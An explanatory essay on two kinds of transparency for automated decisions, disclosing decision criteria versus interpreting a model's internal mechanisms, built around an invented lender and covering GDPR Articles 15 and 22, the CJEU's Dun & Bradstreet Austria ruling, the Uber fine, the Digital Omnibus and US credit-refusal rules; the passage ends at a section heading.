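# Disclosing decision criteria and interpreting mechanisms: two notions of transparency for automated decisions

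## What can be disclosed about a decision

Banks, employers, insurers and public offices use computer models to decide, or help staff decide, who gets a loan, an interview, a policy or a benefit. Regulators and researchers often want these systems to be transparent, but they mean two different things by this. *Criteria-level disclosure* means telling people which considerations a decision rested on and how those considerations affected it, without showing the internal computation. *Mechanism-level interpretability* means describing how a model's internal parts and steps produce its output. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that attempts this for neural networks, the kind of model behind most recent AI.

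The law mostly requires organisations to disclose their decision criteria. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires them to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and United States credit law requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) observes that such regulations require an outcome but leave the method open. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead start with the model's internals and try to work out what its parts do.

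### An invented lender

A small invented case makes the distinctions easier to follow. A lender publishes this rule: take the applicant's yearly income in thousands of euros, subtract 10 for each missed payment, and approve the loan if the result is at least 30. Its model in fact computes

score = income − 10 × missed payments − 15 (if the applicant lives in a listed postcode)

and approves at 30 or more. Ana earns 40,000 euros, has never missed a payment and lives in a listed postcode. Under the published rule she has 40 and passes. The model gives her 25, and the lender refuses her.

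Income and missed payments are *stated criteria*, the reasons the decision-maker gives for its decision. The postcode is an *actual cause* of the refusal, because changing it alone would raise Ana's score to 40. A postcode can also be a *proxy*, an input variable that carries information about another characteristic, often a legally protected one. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, warns that seemingly neutral data can bring race or gender into credit scoring this way.

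The lender may have published the rule in good faith, because a model that learns from past loans can pick up a postcode penalty that nobody typed in. The mismatch is easy to miss because the rule and the model give different decisions only for applicants in the listed postcodes whose result under the published rule is at least 30 but below 45.

What could the lender disclose to Ana? There are at least four candidates.

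1. The input variables that the model uses: income, missed payments, postcode. Ana would learn that her postcode played some part, but not whether it helped or hurt her.
2. The criteria and their weight: what counts for or against an applicant, and how much. The published rule is a disclosure of this type, and a false one.
3. How the output depends on the inputs: what score the model gives for any combination of income, payments and postcode. Anyone who can run the model can find this out by changing one input variable at a time, without looking inside.
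4. The internal computation: the steps by which the model gets from the inputs to the score.

Górski's list of what "logic" might mean in EU consumer credit law ranges from the fact that an AI system was involved, through the data used and their effect in general or in one case, to the formulas that turn inputs into an output. The difference between general and individual effects matters even when all the information disclosed is accurate. Górski points out that a model may give income half the weight across all applicants, while credit history decides a particular application.

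It is also easy to confuse what a model's output depends on with how the model computes it. LIME, a widely used explanation method, tests how a model responds to inputs close to a given case and fits a simple formula to the responses. It might give a doctor "sneeze, headache, no fatigue" as the grounds for a medical model's diagnosis of flu. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, accepts that such a list describes the model's behaviour around that patient. But the model never builds the simple formula. It weighs hundreds or thousands of small factors, and LIME summarises the result from outside the model.

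### Why a network's weights do not read as criteria

With the lender's formula, dependence and computation hardly differ, because the formula is both. Neural networks pull them apart.

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each unit, or neuron, takes in numbers, multiplies each by a stored number (a weight), adds up the products and usually applies a simple further step, such as replacing a negative total with zero. It passes the result to units in the next layer, and the last layer produces the output. During training, a program typically starts with random weights, runs the network on many examples, measures the error and repeatedly adjusts every weight to reduce it. No person picks the values. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand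 the mechanisms it produces.

The word "weight" can mislead here because it has two meanings. In the lender's formula, the number 10 is a stored number and also the weight of a criterion, which is how much a missed payment counts. In a network, a stored weight only links one unit to another. Suppose the lender's model were a tiny network with two units between input and output. The first unit adds up income, plus 5 for each missed payment, plus 10 for a listed postcode. The second adds up 15 for each missed payment and 25 for a listed postcode. The output is the first total minus the second. For Ana that is 50 − 25 = 25, and every applicant gets the same score from the network as from the formula. But someone who read the first unit's weights as criteria would wrongly conclude that missed payments and a listed postcode *help* an applicant.

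Many other weights would produce the same scores (for example, 8 and 18 for missed payments instead of 5 and 15). A reader can cancel the terms and recover the formula by hand when there are two units, but not when there are millions, many of which output zero for one applicant and not for the next.

Looking at the units one by one does not help much either. Sharkey and colleagues report that single neurons often respond to several unrelated kinds of thing, so researchers look instead for *features*, patterns of activity that stand for something recognisable. A network's method can also be unlike anything a person would think of. When researchers trained a small network to add numbers that wrap round, as hours do on a clock, it learned a method based on Fourier transforms, and they understood this method only in retrospect.

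This is odd because nothing is hidden. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, stress that researchers know every weight, can compute the output for any input and can alter any internal value, yet still do not understand the system. Creel makes a similar point about tracing. Given the weights of a fairly small image network, a person could follow a new picture through thousands of neurons and predict the label, but still not know why the network got the picture right or how much each neuron contributed.

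Researchers do sometimes extract something like a criterion, and it is not the one they expected. Creel describes how Google researchers started with random noise and altered it step by step until their image network scored it as a dumbbell. The resulting pictures showed dumbbells with arms attached. The training photographs had perhaps never shown a dumbbell without somebody lifting it, so arms had become part of the network's criterion for a dumbbell.

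### Reasons, causes and convincing accounts

"Why did you refuse me?" can be a request for a justification or for a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) makes a finer distinction between normative reasons, which favour an action, motivating reasons, for which a person acts, and reasons that merely explain the action. For example, the fact that a sugar tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for a finance minister to introduce it. A corrupt minister may introduce the same tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks, in which case the normative reason still exists but does not motivate her. Motivating and explanatory reasons can also differ. Othello's motivating reason for killing Desdemona is her supposed infidelity, but she was faithful, so the killing is explained by his belief that she was not.

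The distinction between justifying and explaining a decision also applies to a lender's model, whether or not the model has motives. Suppose Ana has a neighbour, also in a listed postcode, with the same income of 40 and two missed payments. Under the published rule the neighbour scores 20, so a letter that cites the missed payments justifies the refusal by the lender's own standard. But with a clean record the neighbour would have scored 25 and still been refused. Either the missed payments or the postcode was enough for a refusal, and the letter mentions only the missed payments.

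Writers disagree about whether a justification has to contain the true explanation. In Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a justification shows why a decision is good and need not describe the process that led to it. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), which deals with reason-giving in law, treats explanation as part of justification. The decision-maker identifies the main factors and then adds why the result is right and just. The neighbour's letter is a complete justification in Miller's sense, but it lacks the explanation that the legal sense requires.

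In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. For example, a judge might see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assume that the explanation gives the model's real grounds.

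Asking users does not establish whether an explanation reflects how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed basis of its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights, reject the silly ones and do better at their task, even though none of the highlights had anything to do with how the model worked. The later *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

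Faithfulness comes in degrees, though. An explanation loses information because it simplifies, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that every method would fail a strict yes-or-no test. Suppose the lender writes to Ana that her income was too low. The letter names one actual cause, since with an income of 45 she would have scored 30 and got the loan. But it omits the 15 points that set her apart from someone with the same income and record on the other side of the postcode boundary.

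Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps match too. The lender's true formula matches the two-unit network's outputs perfectly but not its steps, since no stage of the formula corresponds to the network's internal totals of 50 and 25. This hardly matters for Ana's purposes, but it matters a great deal to an engineer who wants to remove the postcode penalty by editing the network.

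### Two earlier ways of dividing the ground

In law, the best-known way to classify explanations comes from *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017), which divides them by subject and timing. An explanation can concern *system functionality*, meaning the general logic, purpose and expected consequences of a system, or a *specific decision*, meaning the reasons and circumstances of one case. It can be given before the decision (ex ante) or after it (ex post). The paper uses this division to argue that the GDPR grants a right to information about systems but not to explanations of individual decisions.

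Wachter and colleagues also use a credit score as their example. Before Ana applies, a lender can tell her what types of data it considers, what the score is for and how the score may affect her interest rate. After the decision, it can also tell her what her score was, what data it used about her and how it weighted that data. A lender can normally explain her specific decision only after making it. Wachter and colleagues allow an exception for simple models that the provider fully discloses. The lender's model is one of these, since with the true formula Ana could have worked out her 25 before applying.

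Creel, a philosopher of science, divides transparency into three kinds by level of description. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn input into output. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and data it used. In the lender's case, these would mean knowing the true formula, how the two units are arranged, and what happened when the program processed Ana's application, such as whether it loaded an outdated list of postcodes.

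Having one of these kinds of transparency does not guarantee having another, as Creel's examples show. Cosmologists ran the same model in two standard software packages, compared the results and found previously unknown coding errors. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, and reading the code would not reveal it. Creel treats biased arrest records as a problem of run transparency too, because the trouble lies in the data and how people collected them. These records feed the scores that some courts use to predict reoffending.

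The two schemes have different audiences. Wachter and colleagues discuss what a provider tells the person it judges. Creel considers only the opacity that skilled makers and users of a system face, and sets aside information that a company conceals. So the lender's formula may be fully transparent to its engineers, in Creel's sense, even if Ana knows nothing about it.

### Why the two notions seem to compete

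Górski makes the sharpest case against technical explanation. He argues that nobody expects a judge to produce the neuron firing patterns that occurred while deciding a case, and that a person refused credit has no use for formulas and numerical weights, but needs the facts, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument connecting them. Creel, who does not object to technical methods, similarly holds that a step-by-step trace of a diagnostic model would be useless to doctors. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) credits the disclosure of proxies and procedures with exposing bias and letting people challenge the basis of erroneous decisions.

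However, a stated criterion is only a claim about how a decision was made. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that the inability to see inside models is "literally a legal blocker" where the law requires explainable decisions, as in mortgage assessments. This assumes that a lender must look inside a model to explain its decisions, which Górski denies. But the underlying worry is sound, because the lender's rule is false even though it is clear, brief and relevant to Ana.

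How much a person can do with stated criteria depends a good deal on how precise they are. Ana can tell without technical help that her refusal contradicts the lender's stated rule, because the rule is exact enough for her to do the sum and get 40. She could not have done this if the lender had said only that it "considers income and payment history". Her neighbour cannot find a contradiction even with the exact rule, because in the neighbour's case the rule and the model agree.

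Mechanistic interpretability is not designed to answer Ana's question. According to Sharkey and colleagues, it began with the question of how a model solves a whole class of problems, while an earlier line of technical work began with the question of why a model made one particular decision. Even a correct account of how a network scores applicants in general might need a good deal of work before it could be applied to one refusal. Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* raises the broader concern that people too readily equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it.

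Some of the disagreement may come from vocabulary. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, notes that writers use "opacity" sometimes for a property of an AI system and sometimes for the situation of the people trying to understand it, so they may be discussing different problems. The lender's formula fits on one line and is opaque to Ana only because nobody has shown it to her. If the lender instead used a network with millions of weights, Ana could see every weight and still not know why the lender refused her.

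## The GDPR and the meaning of "the logic involved"

Since May 2018, an EU lender that lets a computer refuse someone like Ana has owed her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The logic could be the rule that the lender published, the true formula with its postcode penalty, or the multiplications inside the network. The wording also leaves unclear whether Ana is owed an explanation of her own refusal or only a description of how the lender scores people in general. The main authority is now *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), about a phone contract worth €10 a month.

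### When the duties apply

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict whether they will pay their bills. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so Article 22(1) covers Ana's refusal unless an employee played a real part in it.

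The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three situations in which organisations may still take such decisions: the person has expressly consented, the decision is necessary for a contract, or EU or national law authorises it. Under the consent and contract exceptions, Article 22(3) requires the *controller*, the person or body that decides why and how to process personal data, to at least let the affected person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 22(4) also bars decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, with narrow exceptions.

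Three other articles contain the duty to inform, in almost the same words each time.

| Provision | When it applies | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13(2)(f) | The controller collects data from the person | Notice of solely automated decisions, meaningful information about the logic, and the significance and expected consequences |
| Article 14(2)(g) | The controller gets the data from somewhere else | The same |
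| Article 15(1)(h) | The person asks for access | The same |
| Article 22(3) | The controller relies on consent or a contract | Human intervention, a chance to comment and a chance to contest |
| Recital 71 | It accompanies Article 22 | The Article 22(3) safeguards, specific information and an explanation of the decision |

Only Recital 71 mentions an explanation of the decision. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the front of an EU law that give the reasons for it. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital does not create an obligation by itself. Much of the dispute described below comes from this limit on Recital 71's legal force.

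The information duties depend on Article 22. They apply "at least" where there is a solely automated decision, which permits disclosure in other cases without clearly requiring it. If one of the lender's employees reads Ana's file and is free to overrule the score, she may have no claim to the logic at all. Organisations therefore have a reason to put a person somewhere in the process, and courts have to decide whether that person does anything. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, describes a Dutch case in which four Uber drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts for suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the automated result. (The EU's AI Act contains a separate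 right to explanation, in Article 86, that does not require full automation.)

There was also an argument about whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right that the person has to invoke. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) set out both readings in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*. The lender can automate its refusals until somebody objects if Article 22 is a right, but if it is a prohibition, every automated refusal is unlawful from the start unless one of the three exceptions covers it.

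### The dispute over a right to explanation

Goodman and Flaxman started the better-known argument in 2016 with *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*. They thought the duty to give meaningful information about the logic would in effect let people ask for an explanation of any algorithmic decision about them. An adequate explanation would at least show how the input variables relate to the prediction. For instance, a loan applicant could then find out whether the model is less likely to recommend loans to members of a minority.

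Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied that the GDPR contains no such right. Article 22(3) lists the safeguards that a controller must offer, and an explanation is not among them. The European Parliament had wanted to include one, but the final text mentions it only in the recital, which Wachter and her colleagues took to be a deliberate choice. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to inform people when it collects their data or soon after it obtains them. No decision exists yet, so the information can only concern how the system works in general. A person can make a request under Article 15 after the decision, but that article repeats the wording of the other two and refers to "envisaged" consequences, meaning future ones. The three concluded that Article 15 covers the same general information.

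The timing argument is convincing for Articles 13 and 14 but weaker for Article 15, because the same wording can require different information at different times. Before Ana applies, meaningful information about the logic can only be general. After she is refused, it is odd to call information meaningful if it leaves out the reason.

Selbst and Powles made a similar objection in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017). They argued that the right comes from the articles themselves and does not need the recital. The information must be meaningful to the person who receives it, who is usually not an engineer, and must at a minimum let her use her other rights, including the right to contest the decision. They also objected to separating explanations of a system from explanations of a decision. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, someone who knows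 how it works and what data it used can work out why it made a particular decision. This works much less well for a large network than for the lender's formula.

In *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists* (2017), Malgieri and Comandé read the provisions together and replaced "explanation" with "legibility", meaning that people should be able to understand by themselves both the data and how an algorithm uses it, including how this affects them in practice. They also wanted Article 22 to cover decisions in which a human is only nominally involved, so that a controller could not escape the duty by having an employee click "confirm".

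In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Edwards and Veale doubted that a right to explanation would help much. They thought its legal basis was uncertain and narrow, and that the explanations machine learning could provide might not match what the law asks for. More broadly, they worried that such a right leaves enforcement to individuals who mostly lack the time and expertise for it. They put more hope in duties that apply while a system is being built, such as impact assessments and certification, and in other rights such as erasure.

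The debate was mostly about whether the information covers individual decisions and what it is useful for. There was much less discussion of how much of a model's internal workings an explanation must cover, a question the courts did not reach until 2025.

### SCHUFA and the maker of the decision

The Court of Justice first had to settle who must provide the information. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells scores predicting whether people will repay. A lender refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA what the score was based on. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions because it only passed information to lenders.

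In December 2023 the Court rejected that position. It held that producing the score is itself a decision under Article 22(1) if the lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. In this case, an insufficient score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court was worried about a gap in protection that would leave applicants with nobody to ask about the score. The lender makes the formal decision but usually does not know how the agency calculated the score, while the agency knows but could say that it had not made a decision.

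The Court also described Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which a controller can infringe even if the person never invokes it. This settled the question Thouvenin and colleagues had raised, but the Court left some uncertainty about how strongly a lender must rely on a score. A lender that refuses everyone below a cut-off clearly relies on it enough, while one that treats the score as a small part of a long human assessment probably does not. Many cases will fall in between.

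### The ten-euro contract

A woman the Court calls CK wanted to sign or extend a mobile phone contract in Austria. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough for a payment of €10 a month. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court and argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling her anything more.

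Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the agency in October 2019, finding that the agency had not explained how it arrived at CK's score. The agency had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the court did not think this was enough for her to understand the result.

That phrase explains little. Suppose a score is the average of two numbers out of 100, one for age and one for address. The two numbers count equally for every applicant, but one address may earn 90 points and another 10. An applicant told only the weighting therefore does not learn what raised or lowered her score.

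CK had won, but she still did not get her explanation. When she tried to enforce the decision, the City of Vienna refused on the ground that the agency had already done enough, although it had told her nothing new since the ruling. She sued again, and the Administrative Court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what she should receive. The expert's minimum consisted of:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex;
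- the mathematical formula;
- the value that CK received for each factor;
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted the agency to supply a list of scores that it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. With the list, CK could check whether the agency had used the rule it described, instead of having to take its word.

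The Vienna court found clear signs that the information the agency had sent CK was false. That information, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good, yet the profiling behind the refusal had rated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The court therefore asked the Court of Justice what makes information "meaningful", and whether the recipient must be able to tell if it is true.

### An explanation that is neither a formula nor a trace

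The CJEU began its ruling of 27 February 2025 by comparing the language versions of the GDPR, because all are equally valid. The Dutch and Portuguese words for "meaningful" stress that the information is useful, the Romanian word that it is relevant, and the Spanish and Polish words that it is important. The English and German words can refer to how intelligible it is as well as to its value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to meet all of them. For "logic", the Czech text uses a word for procedure and the Polish text a word for principles, and the Court adopted both.

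The Court then considered the purpose of the right. People need information to contest an automated decision, and they cannot contest it properly without understanding the reasons for it. In paragraph 57, the Court concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision-making mechanism worked and of its result. In the terms Wachter and colleagues had used in 2017, this covers both the system and the specific decision. The Court cited Recital 71 in support but located the right in the article, as Selbst and Powles had done. It did not address the argument about timing.

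Paragraph 58 contains the central definition, which gives the person a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to obtain the result. The word "actually" is the most important one for distinguishing stated criteria from actual causes. A lender that sends Ana its published rule has clearly described principles, but it did not apply them to her.

In paragraph 59, the Court held that sending a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It cited earlier guidelines by EU data protection authorities, which advise controllers to find simple ways of telling people about the rationale or the criteria behind a decision. According to the same guidelines, the GDPR does not necessarily require disclosure of the full algorithm.

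The word "mechanism" in paragraph 57 therefore does not have the meaning it has in mechanistic interpretability. The Court requires the controller to disclose the decision criteria, and the disclosure must be true. Simply handing over a full trace of a network's computation would not satisfy the Court, though producing one would be a major achievement in interpretability research.

An adequate letter to Ana could be short. It might tell her that her income counted for 40 points, that her postcode took away 15, and that she needed 30. A list of the input variables would meet one of the Court's requirements in paragraph 61, that the person can understand which of her data the controller used, but it would omit the principles. A letter with the two-unit network's internal totals of 50 and 25 would be accurate but would not help her. The lender's true formula is a borderline case. The Court was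 concerned with complex formulas, and this one fits on one line, so it would probably be adequate with a sentence of explanation.

In paragraph 62, the Court adds that, for profiling like CK's, the national court could find it sufficient for the controller to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This resembles a counterfactual explanation. Because the Court wrote "could", this form is acceptable but not required.

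In paragraph 61 the Court also ruled out complexity as an excuse, so a controller that uses a complicated system owes an explanation just as much as one that uses a simple points table. This may be the most demanding part of the judgment, because even if the invented lender acted in good faith, it would have to find out what rule its model actually applied before it could publish that rule. The Court did not say how a controller should do that, and a duty to disclose criteria may in practice force some controllers to investigate their models.

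In paragraphs 64 and 65, the Court addressed the conflict between CK's good score and the phone operator's decision to refuse her. If the agency had never sent CK the profile it made for the operator, she could demand it as her own personal data. If the "actual" profiling gave a different result from the one the agency had disclosed to her, the meaningful information about the logic must include an explanation of the difference. The agency has to explain the procedure and principles that produced the result used against her, and describing a different calculation is not enough.

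### Checking whether the explanation is true

In question 3(a), its most pointed, the Vienna court asked whether information is "meaningful" only if it is complete enough for the person to determine whether it is accurate, meaning whether the decision was really based on it.

The CJEU did not answer this question with a yes or no. It grouped it with two others and restated all three as the question of whether a person can demand an exhaustive explanation of the procedure and principles applied. The Court described what the explanation must contain and how clear it must be, but did not mention the person verifying it. When it discussed accuracy, in paragraph 63, it meant the accuracy of the personal data. CK can check that her date of birth and address are correct, because the opening words of Article 15(1) entitle her to see those data, but this does not help her check the account of what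 the agency did with them.

A false explanation still breaches the GDPR, since it does not describe what the controller applied, but the breach can be hard to detect. CK was unusually lucky that the score the agency disclosed contradicted the refusal she received. Ana could also spot a contradiction. When a false explanation agrees with the result, as it did for Ana's neighbour, the person has no apparent reason to complain.

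The expert's answer had been to disclose more, including other people's scores. But those scores are other people's personal data, and the formula may be a trade secret. The Court dealt with both problems in the second half of the judgment. A controller that believes the information contains protected material must give that material to the competent supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that a country cannot decide the matter in advance for all cases. It therefore found Austrian law incompatible with the GDPR, because that law denied access, as a rule, where it would compromise a business or trade secret.

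For example, the invented lender might claim that its list of postcodes is a trade secret. It would then have to show the list to the authority, which might decide that Ana should learn how much her own postcode counted against her, but not see the whole list. This partial disclosure fits Recital 63, under which trade secrets should not lead to a refusal of all information.

The arrangement could also be used to verify explanations, since an official who holds both the real formula and the letter to Ana can compare them. The Vienna court had asked whether an authority or court should do this. The CJEU told the authority to balance the interests involved and decide how much access the person gets, but did not expressly tell it to check whether the explanation is true. The handover also happens only when a controller claims that something needs protection, so a controller that claims no secret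 and sends a false account never triggers it. Supervisory authorities can still investigate under Article 58, which gives them a general power to obtain all the information they need for their work, but they first need someone to give them a reason to do so.

### Whether an explanation helps to contest a decision

The Court justified the right to an explanation by its use in contesting decisions, and sceptics think the right is weakest there. An explanation can show Ana that the lender refused her the loan because of her postcode, but it does not show that the lender was wrong to count it. Article 22(3) lets her contest the decision but sets no standard for when she should win, and it does not oblige the lender to lend. She would need another rule, such as one against discrimination, and proof that the lender broke it. The duties also apply only to decisions made without meaningful human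 involvement. Even someone who overcomes these obstacles may find that the dispute no longer matters in practice. CK had a final decision in her favour in October 2019, and more than five years later the courts were still working out what the agency had to tell her about a €10 contract.

One reply is that people can do even less without the information. Custers and Heijne (2022) call the right of access essential for exercising other data protection rights, and it has worked that way in some cases. Turki describes how six Uber drivers requested their data and information about the systems that matched them with passengers, set prices and handled ratings. Drivers for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, brought a similar case. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to disclose specified personal data and meaningful information about certain automated systems, and the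 drivers obtained information that became important to their claims.

These examples support a modest version of the reply. The right produces evidence, which is most useful to people who already have a claim and some help in pursuing it. The examples don't remove Edwards and Veale's doubt about lone individuals, since the largest penalty concerning automated decisions in the same industry followed pressure from a group complaint and a regulator.

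### The Uber fine

The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published on 8 October 2026, summarises a decision by the Dutch data protection authority about drivers who lost access to their accounts. Uber's systems had deactivated accounts temporarily when the systems flagged possible fraud or when customer reviews were too low, and permanently when reviews stayed low. Deactivated drivers could not earn through Uber. The Dutch authority found that Uber had taken fully automated decisions in breach of the GDPR's prohibition and had not told drivers enough about them.

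The complaints came from 171 French drivers through a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The French authority received them, and the Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022. Uber has since stopped the practices and has appealed the fine, so there is no final ruling.

The EDPB lists Articles 22 and 13 as the legal basis for the fine. Article 13 requires controllers to inform people when collecting their data. The list does not include Article 15, which is at issue in CK's case. The fine therefore concerns the use of automated decisions and the failure to inform drivers about them adequately. Despite its size, it does not settle how detailed an explanation must be after a driver asks for one, or how anyone should check whether that explanation is true.

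### Changes in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as national law when it left the EU, and has since changed it. According to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D. This reverses the default for most decisions. Organisations may now take significant decisions by solely automated means if they provide safeguards, and the tighter restrictions remain only for decisions that involve especially sensitive data. The safeguards include information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the outcome.

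A British applicant in Ana's position would still have a claim to some information. But UK courts do not have to follow judgments the Court of Justice has given since the Brexit transition ended. They may take the 2025 ruling into account, or read UK law as requiring less disclosure.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU is also considering changes to the GDPR. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes a package of amendments to many digital laws, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025 and which is estimated to save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029. The part that changes the AI Act is already law, but the part that would change the GDPR is not.

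The Commission wants to let controllers refuse abusive access requests or charge for them. Its proposal would treat a request as abusive if the person made it for purposes other than protecting their data. This would depart from *FT*, a 2023 case about a dentist's records, in which the Court of Justice held that a patient is entitled to a free first copy even if he wants it for a liability claim. Turki reports on a study for the European Trade Union Institute, in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed changes to four past workplace cases, including those against Uber and Ola. They concluded that similar results would become harder to reach, because an employer could object that a worker was only gathering evidence for a dispute.

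The right to an explanation would face the same objection. The Court of Justice based the right on the need to contest decisions, and someone preparing to contest a decision is usually gathering evidence. A controller could therefore try to present using the right for its main purpose as an abuse.

The Commission proposes rewriting Article 22 to permit automated decisions under certain conditions. EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, objects that this abandons the current prohibition, which has limited exceptions. The Commission also wants to loosen the contract exception. At present, a driver can argue that automation was not necessary because a human could have decided just as effectively. Under the proposal, showing that a human could have made the decision would no longer be enough to defeat the claim of necessity. The trade union study found that this change would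 have strengthened Uber's position in the deactivation cases.

The member states, negotiating in the Council, have moved some way from the Commission's text. In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a Council draft that appeared to drop the change to the structure of Article 22. The explanatory text of a later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May, again describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but keeps the point that a controller may automate a decision that a human could also take. Where several automated methods are equally effective, the controller should choose the least intrusive one.

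The May draft also seems to abandon the Commission's test for abusive requests, and would instead require the controller to demonstrate an abusive intention. Its examples include offering to withdraw a request in return for some benefit, and provoking a refusal just to claim compensation. These would not cover an ordinary applicant who wants to know why a lender turned her down. Another example, requests made in order to adversely affect court proceedings, is more troubling for people in CK's position. A company that expects a lawsuit would probably try to stretch this example to cover requests made to collect evidence.

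The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The wording on access and automated decisions may have changed since the May draft, five months earlier. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, and expects the European Parliament to settle its own in February 2027. Negotiations between the institutions can begin only once Parliament has done so, as White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Until they agree on a text and it takes effect, Articles 15 and 22 apply as they stand, and an EU lender that refuses Ana automatically has to explain the rule it actually used.

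## Specific reasons under United States credit law and the EU AI Act

Lenders in the United States have to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a computer or a loan officer made the decision. Congress added this duty in 1976 to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, religion, sex, age or marital status. According to a circular in the Federal Register (2022) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer finance, the duty is meant to discourage discrimination, since lenders know they must explain a refusal, and to help applicants improve their credit or get a mistake corrected.

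Under Regulation B, a lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must also state its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The statement of reasons must be specific and indicate the *principal reasons* for the refusal. A lender breaks this rule if it writes only that she fell short of its internal standards or missed the qualifying score. The same duty applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or declines to raise a credit limit.

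### "Actual reasons", but not how or why

The CFPB's official interpretation of Regulation B, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires a lender's reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, and it "must disclose the actual reasons for denial" even when the applicant cannot see how a factor, such as the age of a car, relates to repaying a loan.

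A nearby comment limits the duty. The lender has to name a factor but "need not describe how or why" it counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence", for instance, without adding that the period was too short.

If Ana's lender were American, it would have to name her postcode if that was a principal reason. It would not have to tell her that the postcode lowered her score by 15 points or that she was only 5 points short. The EU court's ruling on the ten-euro phone contract requires more, because it entitles people to the procedure and principles applied to their data. One advantage of a bare list of factors is that someone with access to the model can quickly check whether the model scored them.

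The American duty to give specific reasons still applies when a human takes part in the decision. When a loan officer decides, the reasons must relate to the factors in the file that the officer reviewed. Some lenders score every application and send borderline cases to an officer. If the officer refuses credit, the lender must draw its reasons from both the score and the officer's review. Article 22 of the GDPR might not apply to such a case, because the officer was involved.

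### Two ways to find a principal reason

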